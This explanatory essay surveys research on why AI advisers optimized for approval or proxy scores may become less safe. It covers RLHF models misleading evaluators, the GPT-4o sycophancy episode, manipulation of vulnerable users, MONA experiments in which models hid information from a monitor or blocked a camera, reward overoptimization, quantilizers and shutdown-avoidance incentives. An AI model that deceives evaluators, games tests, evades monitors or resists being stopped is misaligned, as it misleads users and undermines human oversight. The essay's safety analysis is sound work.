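The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using ratings collected for the same kind of task and one using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

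| Training | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests evaluators were likely to try. One of its programs passed all of an evaluator's own tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

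Greater accuracy could in principle make up for this. At the programming error rates in the table, the trained model would have had to write about 38% fewer wrong programs to keep the number that got past the evaluators from rising.

The experiment is best read as showing that approval and correctness can diverge when evaluators are short of time. The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to today's advisers. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was already small when the study came out. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes could not have read them properly. Even before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options. A wrong answer about a passage isn't a dangerous suggestion, either. The two-test reward also made it easy for a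 faulty program to earn full marks.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for true correctness in the same study, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward was the cause.

### Later evidence on pleasing people

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. The models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, models learned to identify them and behave well with everyone else, so a developer who read a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some cases and made the manipulation subtler in others.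 Because the users were simulated, the study shows that training on user feedback can teach manipulation, but not how often it does so in practice.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides better evidence that real people reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Participants who got flattering replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trains on those ratings will get more flattery. Flattery can also harm the other person in the conflict, who does not rate the replies.

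AI can help reviewers on tasks with a checkable answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to criticize code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, though it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic produced fewer false reports than the critic alone. Reviewers with such help would probably have caught more of the faulty programs that fooled Wen's students. It is harder to see how a critic would be trained to notice bad marriage advice, since no test can settle whether the advice is right.

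### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, a few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Besides flattering users, the updated model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

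OpenAI's explanation closely fits what we would expect from rewarding user approval. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the model's memory of earlier conversations might also have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

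The checks before release also failed. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

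This is one company's account of its own mistake, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. But it is a real case of an update that scored better with users and gave them worse advice. People outside the company noticed within days because the flattery was crude. An update that made harmful advice slightly more persuasive might have lasted much longer.

### Rewarding each step by foresight

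One remedy limits what an adviser can gain from misleading its judges. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed it in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to address plans in which an early step sets up a high score later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets credit for an action according to everything that follows from it:

credit for a step = reward now + rewards from later steps

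MONA cuts off the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement of the step itself:

credit for a step = reward now + overseer's approval of the step

The system is "myopic" because training never rewards it for what happens later, but the overseer considers whether the step is likely to lead to a good outcome, which makes the approval "non-myopic".

One of the paper's experiments has a language model write tests for a program and then write the program, which earns a reward if it passes. Suppose thorough tests give the program a 50% chance of passing, and trivial ones a 100% chance. Ordinary training then credits the trivial tests with 1 point and the thorough ones with 0.5, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer might give the thorough tests 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.1. The later pass no longer counts towards the tests, so the model learns to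 write thorough ones. (These numbers are invented.)

The experiment had much the same result. Ordinary training made the model better at passing its own tests, but its programs got worse by an independent standard. The model kept writing sensible tests when trained with MONA, and its programs improved.

In another experiment, a model prepared information about a loan application and then used it to make a decision. The training rewarded decisions that matched a biased record, while a monitor penalized open references to the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on the nationality in a hidden form. MONA removed the incentive to do this because it did not reward the preparation step for the results of the decision step. In the last experiment, a program pushed boxes into a hole on a grid. The designers wanted only one box moved, and a camera ended the task when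 it detected that this had happened. The program given ordinary training blocked the camera with a box and kept pushing boxes into the hole. The program trained with MONA moved one box and did not block the camera.

In all these cases, the overseer only had to avoid approving of the step that set up the trick, which it could do without detecting the trick itself. For instance, it might have seen no good reason to push a box in front of the camera.

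MONA limits a system's usefulness because the system can't learn a good plan whose steps look pointless to the overseer. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. A system trained by MONA with those commentators as overseers would have learned to avoid the move. Developers could let overseers revise their approval after seeing how earlier plans turned out, which would recover some of these moves. But if a trick had produced good-looking results, the overseers would start approving its steps too. The experiments give little evidence of how much usefulness would be lost. MONA's systems did earn less of the measured reward, but in these settings the extra reward came from cheating, so losing it didn't make the systems less useful.

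MONA also doesn't prevent deception within a single step. Wen's question-answering model produced its choice and its argument in one answer, and a flattering reply from GPT-4o could get a thumbs-up immediately. An overseer who likes the flattery will approve it under MONA as well. The method stops an adviser from learning to influence its judges' future reactions over several steps, but it still depends on someone judging each step well.

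### When declining is enough

Human review keeps useful suggestions safe when people can test the result without relying on the adviser's explanation. For example, a reviewer can run a program against tests the adviser has never seen, or try a pest treatment in an empty building. Review by reading alone is weaker, particularly when developers trained the adviser on the approval of similar readers, because its mistakes will then tend to be the ones those readers miss.

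The danger also depends on how the plan goes wrong. Amodei argued in 2013 that plans that veer off gradually are much less dangerous, because people can stop following an adviser once its recommendations start turning out badly. He worried about a long series of good suggestions followed by a single catastrophic one. People can handle the gradual case by acting in small, reversible steps and checking the results of each before taking the next. In the other case, they need to recognize the bad suggestion before anyone acts on it, even though the adviser's good record gives them reason to be less careful.

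People can always refuse suggestions they don't understand. A driver loses little by ignoring a strange route, but refusing the malaria cure would let many people die, since the disease kills about 600,000 a year. A committee would be under enormous pressure to approve a working cure even if nobody could explain one of its components.

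## How stronger search can pull usefulness and safety apart

A committee reviewing the malaria cure would see only the highest-scoring plan of those the planner had compared. Comparing more plans raises the top score. Whether it also raises the danger depends on what sort of plan gets the very highest scores.

*Search strength* is how hard a system selects for a high score, for example how many candidate actions it compares. In the simplest method, *best-of-n*, the system draws n candidates at random and proposes the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is disastrous, and that disastrous actions always score higher than harmless ones. The system then proposes a disaster whenever there is at least one among its candidates:

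chance of disaster = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 10 candidates, the chance that the system proposes a disaster is about 1%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 10,000 the system almost always proposes one. Its knowledge and goal are the same in each case, and only the number of options it looks at changes.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that disasters score highest. The table compares that assumption with two alternatives. In the first, disasters score no differently from other actions. In the second, the top-scoring 1% of actions are all harmless and the disasters score just below them.

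| Candidates compared | Disasters score highest | Disasters score like other actions | Disasters score just below the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

If disasters score like everything else, stronger search doesn't change the risk. In the last column, the risk peaks at about 95 candidates and then falls almost to zero, because a strong search nearly always finds a candidate that scores higher than a disaster. If disasters score lowest, as a crash does for a car scored on reaching its destination, comparing two candidates cuts the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. Stronger search can therefore make an adviser safer or more dangerous, and critics need a reason to expect disasters to get the very highest scores.

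The risk also depends on how rare disasters are among the candidates. If developers trained a model so well that only 1 in a million of its candidates was disastrous, the best of 1,000 would be a disaster 0.1% of the time. The system would have to compare a million candidates for that chance to reach 63%. Careful training therefore allows a stronger search at the same risk, but if the disasters still score highest, a search that keeps growing will eventually make them likely.

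### Scores that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason to expect problems when search is strong. Resources are limited, so a system can often increase what its score counts by diverting resources from what the score leaves out.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the site's value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers decide to score only revenue and engagement.

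Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each. (These starting values are invented.) A system that raises the score step by step might take the site through these states:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

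At first the score and the total value rise together. Then the total value falls below where it started, while the score keeps climbing. A designer who watched only the score would think the site was still improving.

The paper's main theorem covers worse cases, in which the total value eventually falls below any level anyone cares to name. It needs several conditions:

- People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs.
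- The score stays fixed, rises with each attribute it counts, and omits at least one.
- The system keeps going until the score is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do that much damage.

Under these conditions, the result holds whatever method the system uses to raise its score. The fourth condition is fairly common. Roughly, this condition holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less compared with what it takes to achieve.

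The third and fifth are more doubtful. Real systems usually stop well short of the highest possible score, and the theorem doesn't show how soon the decline begins. There is also a limit to how bad many of the omitted things can get. When heat ruined the paintings in the warehouse, for example, the owner lost only the paintings. The theorem is most worrying for things that can get much worse than anyone would accept, such as public health.

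Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the system to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. But designers who can't list those attributes will struggle to tell a system to leave them alone. The second is to keep updating the score. On the website, revenue and engagement were the right things to raise at first, and someone who checked regularly could have stopped the system at 20. The paper proves that this can work if the system doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted attributes and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. The system also has to let people change the score.

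A score can also go wrong by counting too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a score that gives a small reward for reaching something that is only a means to the real goal. If a long wait without reward follows reaching the goal, the system can earn a higher average reward by staying at the means forever.

### How much information a safe score needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to work out how complete a score would have to be. They study systems that developers reward for outcomes using a fixed score. In their model, random behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe takes skill. For example, a robot running an untrained neural network falls over and stays there.

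One of their examples is an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. It scores higher when there are fewer outages and when its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes raise its score, but they also raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

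Their main theorem sets a minimum for how much information about people's wishes a safe score must contain:

information ≥ gap ÷ attainability

*Attainability* is the chance that a capable system could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, measured for the outcome it could most reliably achieve. It is tiny when outcomes are very detailed, so the score has to identify many safe outcomes in case the first ones turn out to be impossible. The *gap* is how far safe performance exceeds what a powerful system with an arbitrary goal would produce.

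Suppose safe performance is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an arbitrary goal would produce about 0.01. The gap is then 2.3 bits. If attainability is one in a billion, the score needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Nobody could write that much by hand, but language models learn from far more text. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger, since describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes. Nobody has measured either number, so the theorem can't settle whether a safe score is practical.

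The proof also assumes that the system can't use what it learns about the value of one outcome to judge any other, which seems to be the weakest point in the argument. People's values are related, so anyone who knows that a flooded kitchen is bad can guess that a flooded bathroom is bad too. The paper relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters of equally good outcomes, and argues that there would still be too many clusters. But it still assumes that the system can't generalize from one cluster to another, and language models generalize much more broadly.

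The paper's more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law, is that some score with very little information about what people want will improve on the safe starting point, provided the search is weak enough. The theorem doesn't identify the score or the right search strength, so developers would have to find both by experiment.

### What happened when researchers strengthened the search

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. They studied *reward models*, which predict people's ratings in RLHF. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked how the gold model rated them.

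One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge". Its top choice among 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which it scored nearly four times as high as the sponge but the gold model scored much lower than the sponge. Its top choice among 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, and the gold model's scores were evidently not perfect either. But averaged over many questions, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell as the number of answers grew.

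The researchers described this with two curves. They measured how far selection had moved the answers from the original model's using d, the square root of a standard statistical distance called the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly as n increases. The fitted curves are

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

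Here α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors eat into that gain. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

- best-of-n: d = α/2β
- reinforcement learning: d = e^(α/β − 1)

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which means comparing about 1,400 candidates, with a gold score of 1.25. If β is 0.4 instead, the curve peaks at only 12 candidates, with half the gold score. The safe amount of search can therefore depend heavily on how reliable the proxy is.

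Larger reward models reached higher gold scores, and their β fell smoothly as they grew. This gives some support to the trend claim, if developers improve their evaluators along with their advisers. Increasing the size of the model that wrote the answers from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters didn't make the problem worse. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This comparison covers only two sizes, but it suggests that a larger adviser isn't automatically better at exploiting its evaluator.

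It also matters that the gold score fell instead of levelling off, because random noise in the proxy would not cause a fall in the simple case where both quality and noise follow a bell curve. If noise were the only error, answers with higher proxy scores would still be better on average, though by less than the proxy predicted. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mostly from systematic errors on unfamiliar answers. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then give top marks to answers that are far too long. Errors like these push bad answers towards the top of the ranking, as in the first column of the disaster table.

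Those models are now old, but later work has found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter judge, proxies with up to 4 billion parameters, and searches of up to 8,192 answers. They asked how the best achievable improvement depends on the amount of feedback, and found that it grows roughly as

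√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the allowed KL divergence. More search therefore stops helping once K passes about ln M. For best-of-n, this means that a developer who has reached the limit and wants to benefit from comparing 100 times as many candidates needs at least about 100 times as much feedback. The returns are also poor. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

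This slow growth fits the experimental results clearly better than growth in proportion to M or to its square root. The exact formula is less certain, since plain ln M fits almost as well and sometimes slightly better. The theory behind the formula assumes that the proxy makes the best possible use of its data, so too much search stops helping but does no damage. The fall that Gao and colleagues saw requires a proxy with worse errors.

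None of these experiments measured danger. A low gold score meant a poor answer, so the experiments showed the proxy score diverging from usefulness. A proxy that is wrong about the quality of unfamiliar answers will probably be wrong about their harm too, but that is an inference.

### Choosing at random from the better options

Developers can limit search without knowing which actions are disastrous. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes one way to do this, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to their original weights.

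This puts a limit on harm. An action outside the top fraction has no chance of selection, and for the rest the chance goes up by a factor of 1/q. So for every action,

chance under the quantilizer ≤ ordinary chance ÷ q

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action would do, and adding up over all actions, gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of ordinary actions ÷ q

In the disaster example, 1 in 1,000 ordinary actions is disastrous. With q = 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most 0.001/0.01, or 10%, however the score ranks the actions. If the disasters score highest, they all fall in the top 1% and the chance is exactly 10%, whereas the best of 10,000 candidates is almost always a disaster.

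Best-of-n has a similar limit. It can only choose an action that the system has drawn, so drawing n candidates multiplies the ordinary risk by at most n. With 100 candidates, the chosen action is a disaster 9.5% of the time, about the same as with q = 0.01. Most of the protection therefore comes from limiting the search, which either method can do.

The bound is useful only if ordinary actions are very safe, because even a 10% chance of disaster is terrible. If 1 in a million ordinary actions were disastrous, q = 0.01 would limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 per decision, but the risk builds up over many decisions. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on which actions count as ordinary, and that they do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to turn out extremely well or extremely badly.

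The bound also limits the benefits. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure malaria, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10 million chance of choosing it. Lowering q far enough to find the cure reliably would remove nearly all the protection. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that skilled people already do well and are least helpful for the discoveries people most want from powerful AI.

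Quantilizers have become easier to build since 2015. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a natural way to build one is to give a generative model suitable conditions and then sample from it. A generative model produces examples like those it learned from, so a language model could supply ordinary actions this way, although some of the advice in its training text is bad.

### Gaining resources and avoiding interruption

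*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that effective large plans, whatever their goal, tend to include gaining resources and avoiding interruption. This shared tendency may also put harmful large plans near the top of the ranking.

In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) tells the story of Mickey's broom and cauldron, then discusses the difficulty of adding a button that suspends the machine. He told Nautilus that the broom does its assigned task all too well, rather than rebelling against Mickey.

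Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Once the cauldron looks full, the broom might be 99% sure that it is. Another bucket would make it 99.9% sure, and the score has no penalty for a wet floor, so the broom keeps pouring. Now suppose Mickey installs a stop button, and there is a 5% chance that he will press it before the cauldron is full. If the broom leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it hides the button first, its expected score is nearly 1, so it has a reason to hide the button even without any wish to survive. Mickey could give the broom a score of 1 whenever he presses the button, but then it might do best by frightening him into pressing it.

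Interruption matters more in longer plans. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that funders will cancel a project. A ten-year project then has about a 60% chance of finishing (0.95¹⁰), so making it impossible to cancel would add about 40 percentage points, whether the goal is to cure malaria or to sell more soft drinks. The chance of cancellation on any single day is about 0.014%, so an adviser planning an afternoon's work would gain almost nothing by preventing it. Even an adviser that doesn't want power for itself could recommend a plan that stops the funders from cancelling, and the user would carry it out.

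Whether such a step is worthwhile also depends on the system's ability. Suppose that funders cancel the project at once if they catch someone trying to take away their power to cancel it. Leaving them alone gives a 60% chance of finishing, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. A weak system gets the best score by cooperating. Once its chance of success passes 60%, its best plan is to make the attempt, though its goal hasn't changed. This is one way that Bostrom's slogan, that smarter systems are safer at first and more dangerous later, could prove true.

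Some people go further and argue that the systems that developers build will probably seize resources, because most possible goals would lead a powerful system to do so. Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows applies here too, since developers don't pick systems at random.

This is a good objection to counting possibilities, but a search isn't random either, because it picks whatever scores highest. If airlines chose planes by how fresh the cabin air was on the ground, open windows would be common. The risk therefore depends on whether a particular score ranks plans that seize resources above plans that don't. Often it won't, because buying what you need is usually easier than taking it, and evaluators will mark down a power grab when they see one. Instrumental convergence is therefore a stronger reason to worry about advisers that make long plans for a fixed goal, where evaluators can't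 follow every step, than about powerful AI in general.

### Would the change be sudden?

People who expect usefulness and safety to diverge at some level of capability have at least three different thresholds in mind. The search might find actions that the evaluator never considered, the system might become able to influence its evaluator, or the system's effects might become irreversible.

The evidence suggests that the first would usually be gradual. Gao and colleagues found smooth curves. They chose their best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it on searches of up to 60,000. In the disaster example, the risk rises from 10% at about 105 candidates to 90% at about 2,300. If developers doubled their search strength every year, that rise would take more than four years. But if they made it ten times stronger between two releases, the risk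 could jump from 10% to about 65%, so even a smooth curve can look sudden to people who see only a few points on it.

The link between usefulness and safety could change more sharply once a model can influence its evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that their curves might no longer hold for models that could. They also note that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found abrupt changes in some settings. In the power grid example, simulation tests push the agent towards safe code until it alters the simulator, after which they no longer push it towards anything useful. But influence comes in degrees. The small models that Wen and colleagues trained already misled human evaluators, so some of this change has happened in a mild form that researchers could study.

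Whether harm is irreversible depends on the task as well as on capability. A weak chatbot can contribute to one person's death, but a powerful system might do damage from which a whole society couldn't recover. Updating the score wouldn't help then, because people need time to notice a problem and respond. In *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Soares argues that intelligence has threshold effects and that people won't get to try again with superintelligence. If he is right about the second point, even a slow rise in risk could end in sudden catastrophe, because nobody could learn from the first catastrophic failure.

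The order of the thresholds matters because developers will have time to learn from mistakes if advisers mislead people in small, recoverable ways long before they can do irreversible damage. So far this seems to be what is happening. The ten-year project still calls for caution, because a system that doesn't interfere with the funders at a 59% chance of success but restricts them at 61% gives no warning. But different projects have different break-even points. If a project had only a 10% chance of surviving, the attempt would be worthwhile for a much weaker system, so people would probably see some clumsy attempts before they faced a competent one.

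## Scoring harm separately from usefulness

Limiting the search reduces the damage that a bad score can do. Developers can also improve the score by adding a *harm estimate*, a system's predicted probability that an action causes serious harm. They must then decide how to use both usefulness and the harm estimate to select an answer. Three common ways to do this can lead to different answers from the same list.

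Suppose someone asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the adviser considers five answers. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Usefulness | Harm estimate | Usefulness − 100 × harm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use a plunger | 50 | 0.001 | 49.9 |
| Use a drain snake (a long flexible wire) | 70 | 0.01 | 69 |
| Pour in caustic soda | 85 | 0.04 | 81 |
| Pour in caustic soda, then acid | 95 | 0.30 | 65 |

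An adviser that ranks answers by a single combined score, as in the last column, picks caustic soda. If it instead picks the most useful answer with a harm estimate of at most 0.02, it recommends the drain snake. In the third arrangement, the adviser picks the most useful answer and a separate program checks it against the same limit. The adviser proposes soda followed by acid, the program blocks it, and the user gets no answer. If the adviser may try again, it next proposes plain caustic soda, which the program also blocks, and then the drain snake, which passes.

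Under a combined score, enough usefulness can outweigh any risk. If soda followed by acid had a usefulness of 115, it would score 85 and win, despite a 30% chance of hurting someone. A limit on risk excludes that answer however useful it is. But a limit doesn't account for differences in risk among the answers it allows, so an answer with 19 times the risk of another (0.019 instead of 0.001) would win if it were one point more useful.

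A separate check is convenient because another team can build it and attach it to an existing adviser. But if the adviser gives no weight to harm, safety depends entirely on the check.

### Helpful and harmless in training

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic measured how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. They collected two sets of human judgements. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a language model for help and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, such as help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two.

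Reward models trained only on the helpfulness judgements did far worse than chance at telling which reply was less harmful. Reward models trained only on harmlessness did just as badly at judging helpfulness. Assistants trained only to be helpful were also much easier to provoke than those trained to be both helpful and harmless.

This is evidence against the aim claim, but mainly for users who intend harm. If someone wants to rob a bank, a more helpful reply will usually do more harm. The man looking for a salt substitute didn't want to hurt anyone, and the two goals may conflict much less often for users like him.

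Training for harmlessness caused a different problem. Early in the project, the models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can easily learn to get a very good harmlessness score by saying it can't answer. The workers had also marked only the worse replies, so the data showed the model what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. The researchers wanted a model that would keep talking, as a hostage negotiator does, and explain why the request is harmful. They partly solved the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help.

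The conflict was milder in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter reward model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. This supports the trend claim for evaluators that learn from both kinds of judgement, but the large models still did worse than chance when they learned from only one kind.

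### A weight that adjusts itself

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, tried to avoid choosing the weight by hand. They trained one model to score helpfulness and a second, the *cost model*, to score harmfulness. A cost above zero means that a reply is harmful. Their objective was to

maximize average helpfulness, while keeping average cost at or below a limit

To do this, the training program maximizes a combined score whose weight, λ, changes as training goes on:

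average helpfulness − λ × (average cost − limit)

While the average harm score is above the limit, the program raises λ, which increases the penalty for harmful replies. Once the score falls below the limit, the program lowers λ so that the model doesn't become needlessly cautious.

In the drain example, the adviser recommends caustic soda at a weight of 100. The soda's harm estimate of 0.04 is over the limit of 0.02, so the weight rises. Above 500, the adviser recommends the drain snake, which has a harm estimate of 0.01, and the weight starts to fall. The adviser does best by recommending the snake two-thirds of the time and caustic soda one-third of the time, which gives an average harm estimate of exactly 0.02. A limit on every answer would never allow the soda. Dai and colleagues originally wanted such a limit, but it is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited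 the average instead.

The researchers started from Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and ran three rounds of training. On their test questions, many of which they wrote to provoke harmful replies, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. The researchers then compared the first round, which used an adjustable weight, with training at seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the best fixed weights did less well than the adjustable one.

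Separating the goals also made the workers' task easier. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

The experiment shows that developers can improve both scores together, at least when they start from a model that did badly on both. Later researchers have tried to replace the average with a stricter requirement. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that stays within the limit with high statistical confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores.

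### The most helpful safe answer

Many developers used to train models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes why OpenAI moved away from this. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information.

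For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the answer instead of guessing the user's intent:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer scores 0 for safety and earns nothing however helpful it is, as it would under a limit. In borderline cases, greater helpfulness can still outweigh a lower safety score. An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety beats one that scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A bare refusal earns little, but a refusal that explains the problem and offers a safe alternative can earn much more. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

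Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. Human reviewers judged the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
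| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The rest of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. GPT-5's mistakes also tended to be less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

The comparison of the smaller models is the better test of the method, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. In that comparison, helpfulness rose a lot and safety hardly changed, which suggests that refusal training had been reducing usefulness without improving safety. But OpenAI was testing its own products, and the prompts covered illicit behaviour, sexual content, hate and private data. Dangerous dietary advice to a well-meaning user doesn't fit any of these categories, so the results are weak evidence about that sort of harm.

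### A predictor without goals

In all these methods, one model learns both to help and to avoid harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the two jobs. Its *Scientist AI* would have no goals of its own. When another AI proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. For example, Scientist AI could check a software patch before an agent installs it.

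The Scientist AI proposal depends on the knowledge claim but is meant to work without the aim claim. Like the prediction step in Karnofsky's program, Scientist AI would forecast the results of actions but not choose which to take. The design is meant to make safety depend on forecasts because data can correct bad forecasts but not bad goals.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how developers might train such a system. Most of them work at LawZero or with it, a nonprofit that Bengio's team uses to develop the idea. Two of their requirements matter most:

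- Training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A predictor that gained from being believed, or from making people act in some way, would have a reason to mislead them.
- The training data must distinguish facts from claims. If a company says that its product is safe, the data record only that the company said so. The predictor has to work out separately whether the product is safe.

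The second requirement is meant to stop the system from picking up human drives by imitating what people write.

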